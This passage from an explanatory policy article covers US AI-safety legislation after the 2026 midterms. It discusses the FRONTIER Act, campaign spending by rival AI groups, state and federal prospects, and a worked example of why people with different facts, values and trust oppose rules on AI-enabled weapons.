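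This is sound advice for known weapons, and it leads naturally to measures such as DNA screening. It is harder to follow for novel weapons, because nobody knows all the steps to a weapon that does not exist, and anyone who worked them out in detail should not publish them. A general outline can still be useful.

### What the election changed

The shift in Washington began before the vote. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that such a serious bipartisan bill would have been "a pipe dream" not long before, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*.

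Both camps then spent heavily on the congressional elections. Public First, which Amodei and other safety advocates fund, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's record looks better partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

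Money probably did not decide who controls Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups largely stayed out of the general election after fighting over the primaries. But they did affect individual candidates: Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores in his primary, although Public First spent $15 million to help him. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's support and will soon be able to vote on whether federal law should override those bills.

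Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Trahan could therefore pass her stricter version of the FRONTIER Act in the House without Obernolte. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could also veto the bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override him. This Congress could plausibly make the accord's audits compulsory, but it is unlikely to require a licence for every powerful model.

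The states may matter more. Democrats took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues, so companies could soon face several new sets of rules. Obernolte already argues that developers should not face 50 different requirements. As state laws multiply, companies will have a stronger reason to accept binding federal duties in exchange for a single standard. But Democrats who just won on promises of stricter oversight have less reason to offer that deal.

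The midterm election gave Congress a reason to pass something on AI, but very little guidance on where to set a threshold for novel weapons. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that AI came closest to being on the ballot in local measures about data centres.

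### Facts, values and trust

People can oppose the same rule for unrelated reasons. In the earlier invented example, a rule costs 10 and removes a 20% chance of losing 100. Each opponent in the table changes one number.

| | Chance of danger | Chance the rule works | Cost of the rule | Expected loss with the rule | Expected loss without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporter | 20% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
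| Doubts the danger | 5% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Distrusts the regulator | 20% | 40% | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Cares more about delayed research | 20% | 100% | 25 | 25 | 20 |

A convincing experiment might persuade people who doubt the danger. It would do little to persuade people who expect the regulator to fail, but they might want a right of appeal or an expiry date. People who put more weight on research might accept a rule that gave vetted biologists quick access to the models.

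Individual opponents combine these reasons. Ramez Naam, a futurist who thinks a civilisation-ending virus is out of reach, mainly disputes the facts. He and Smith began to agree much more once Smith described his six defences, even though Naam had not changed his mind about the virus. Sacks also questions the evidence, but his comparison with the DMV expresses a distrust of slow government offices that better evidence of danger would not resolve.

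Biologists also disagree about whom to trust. Kristian Andersen, a virologist, said the work in Anthropic's published cases was basic research and worried that a company could decide what was dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson, also a virologist, trusts his fellow academics less. He points out that the researchers in those cases tried to hide who they were, and says scientists have defended dangerous experiments before.

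Safety advocates do not fully trust the government either. A week before the coalition wrote to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the confidential framework under which officials test models. These campaigners are worried about secrecy, while Sacks fears that a testing office would delay every release. Congress could partly meet both objections by setting officials a firm deadline for each test and requiring them to publish their general methods and verdicts, while keeping the details of weapons tests classified.
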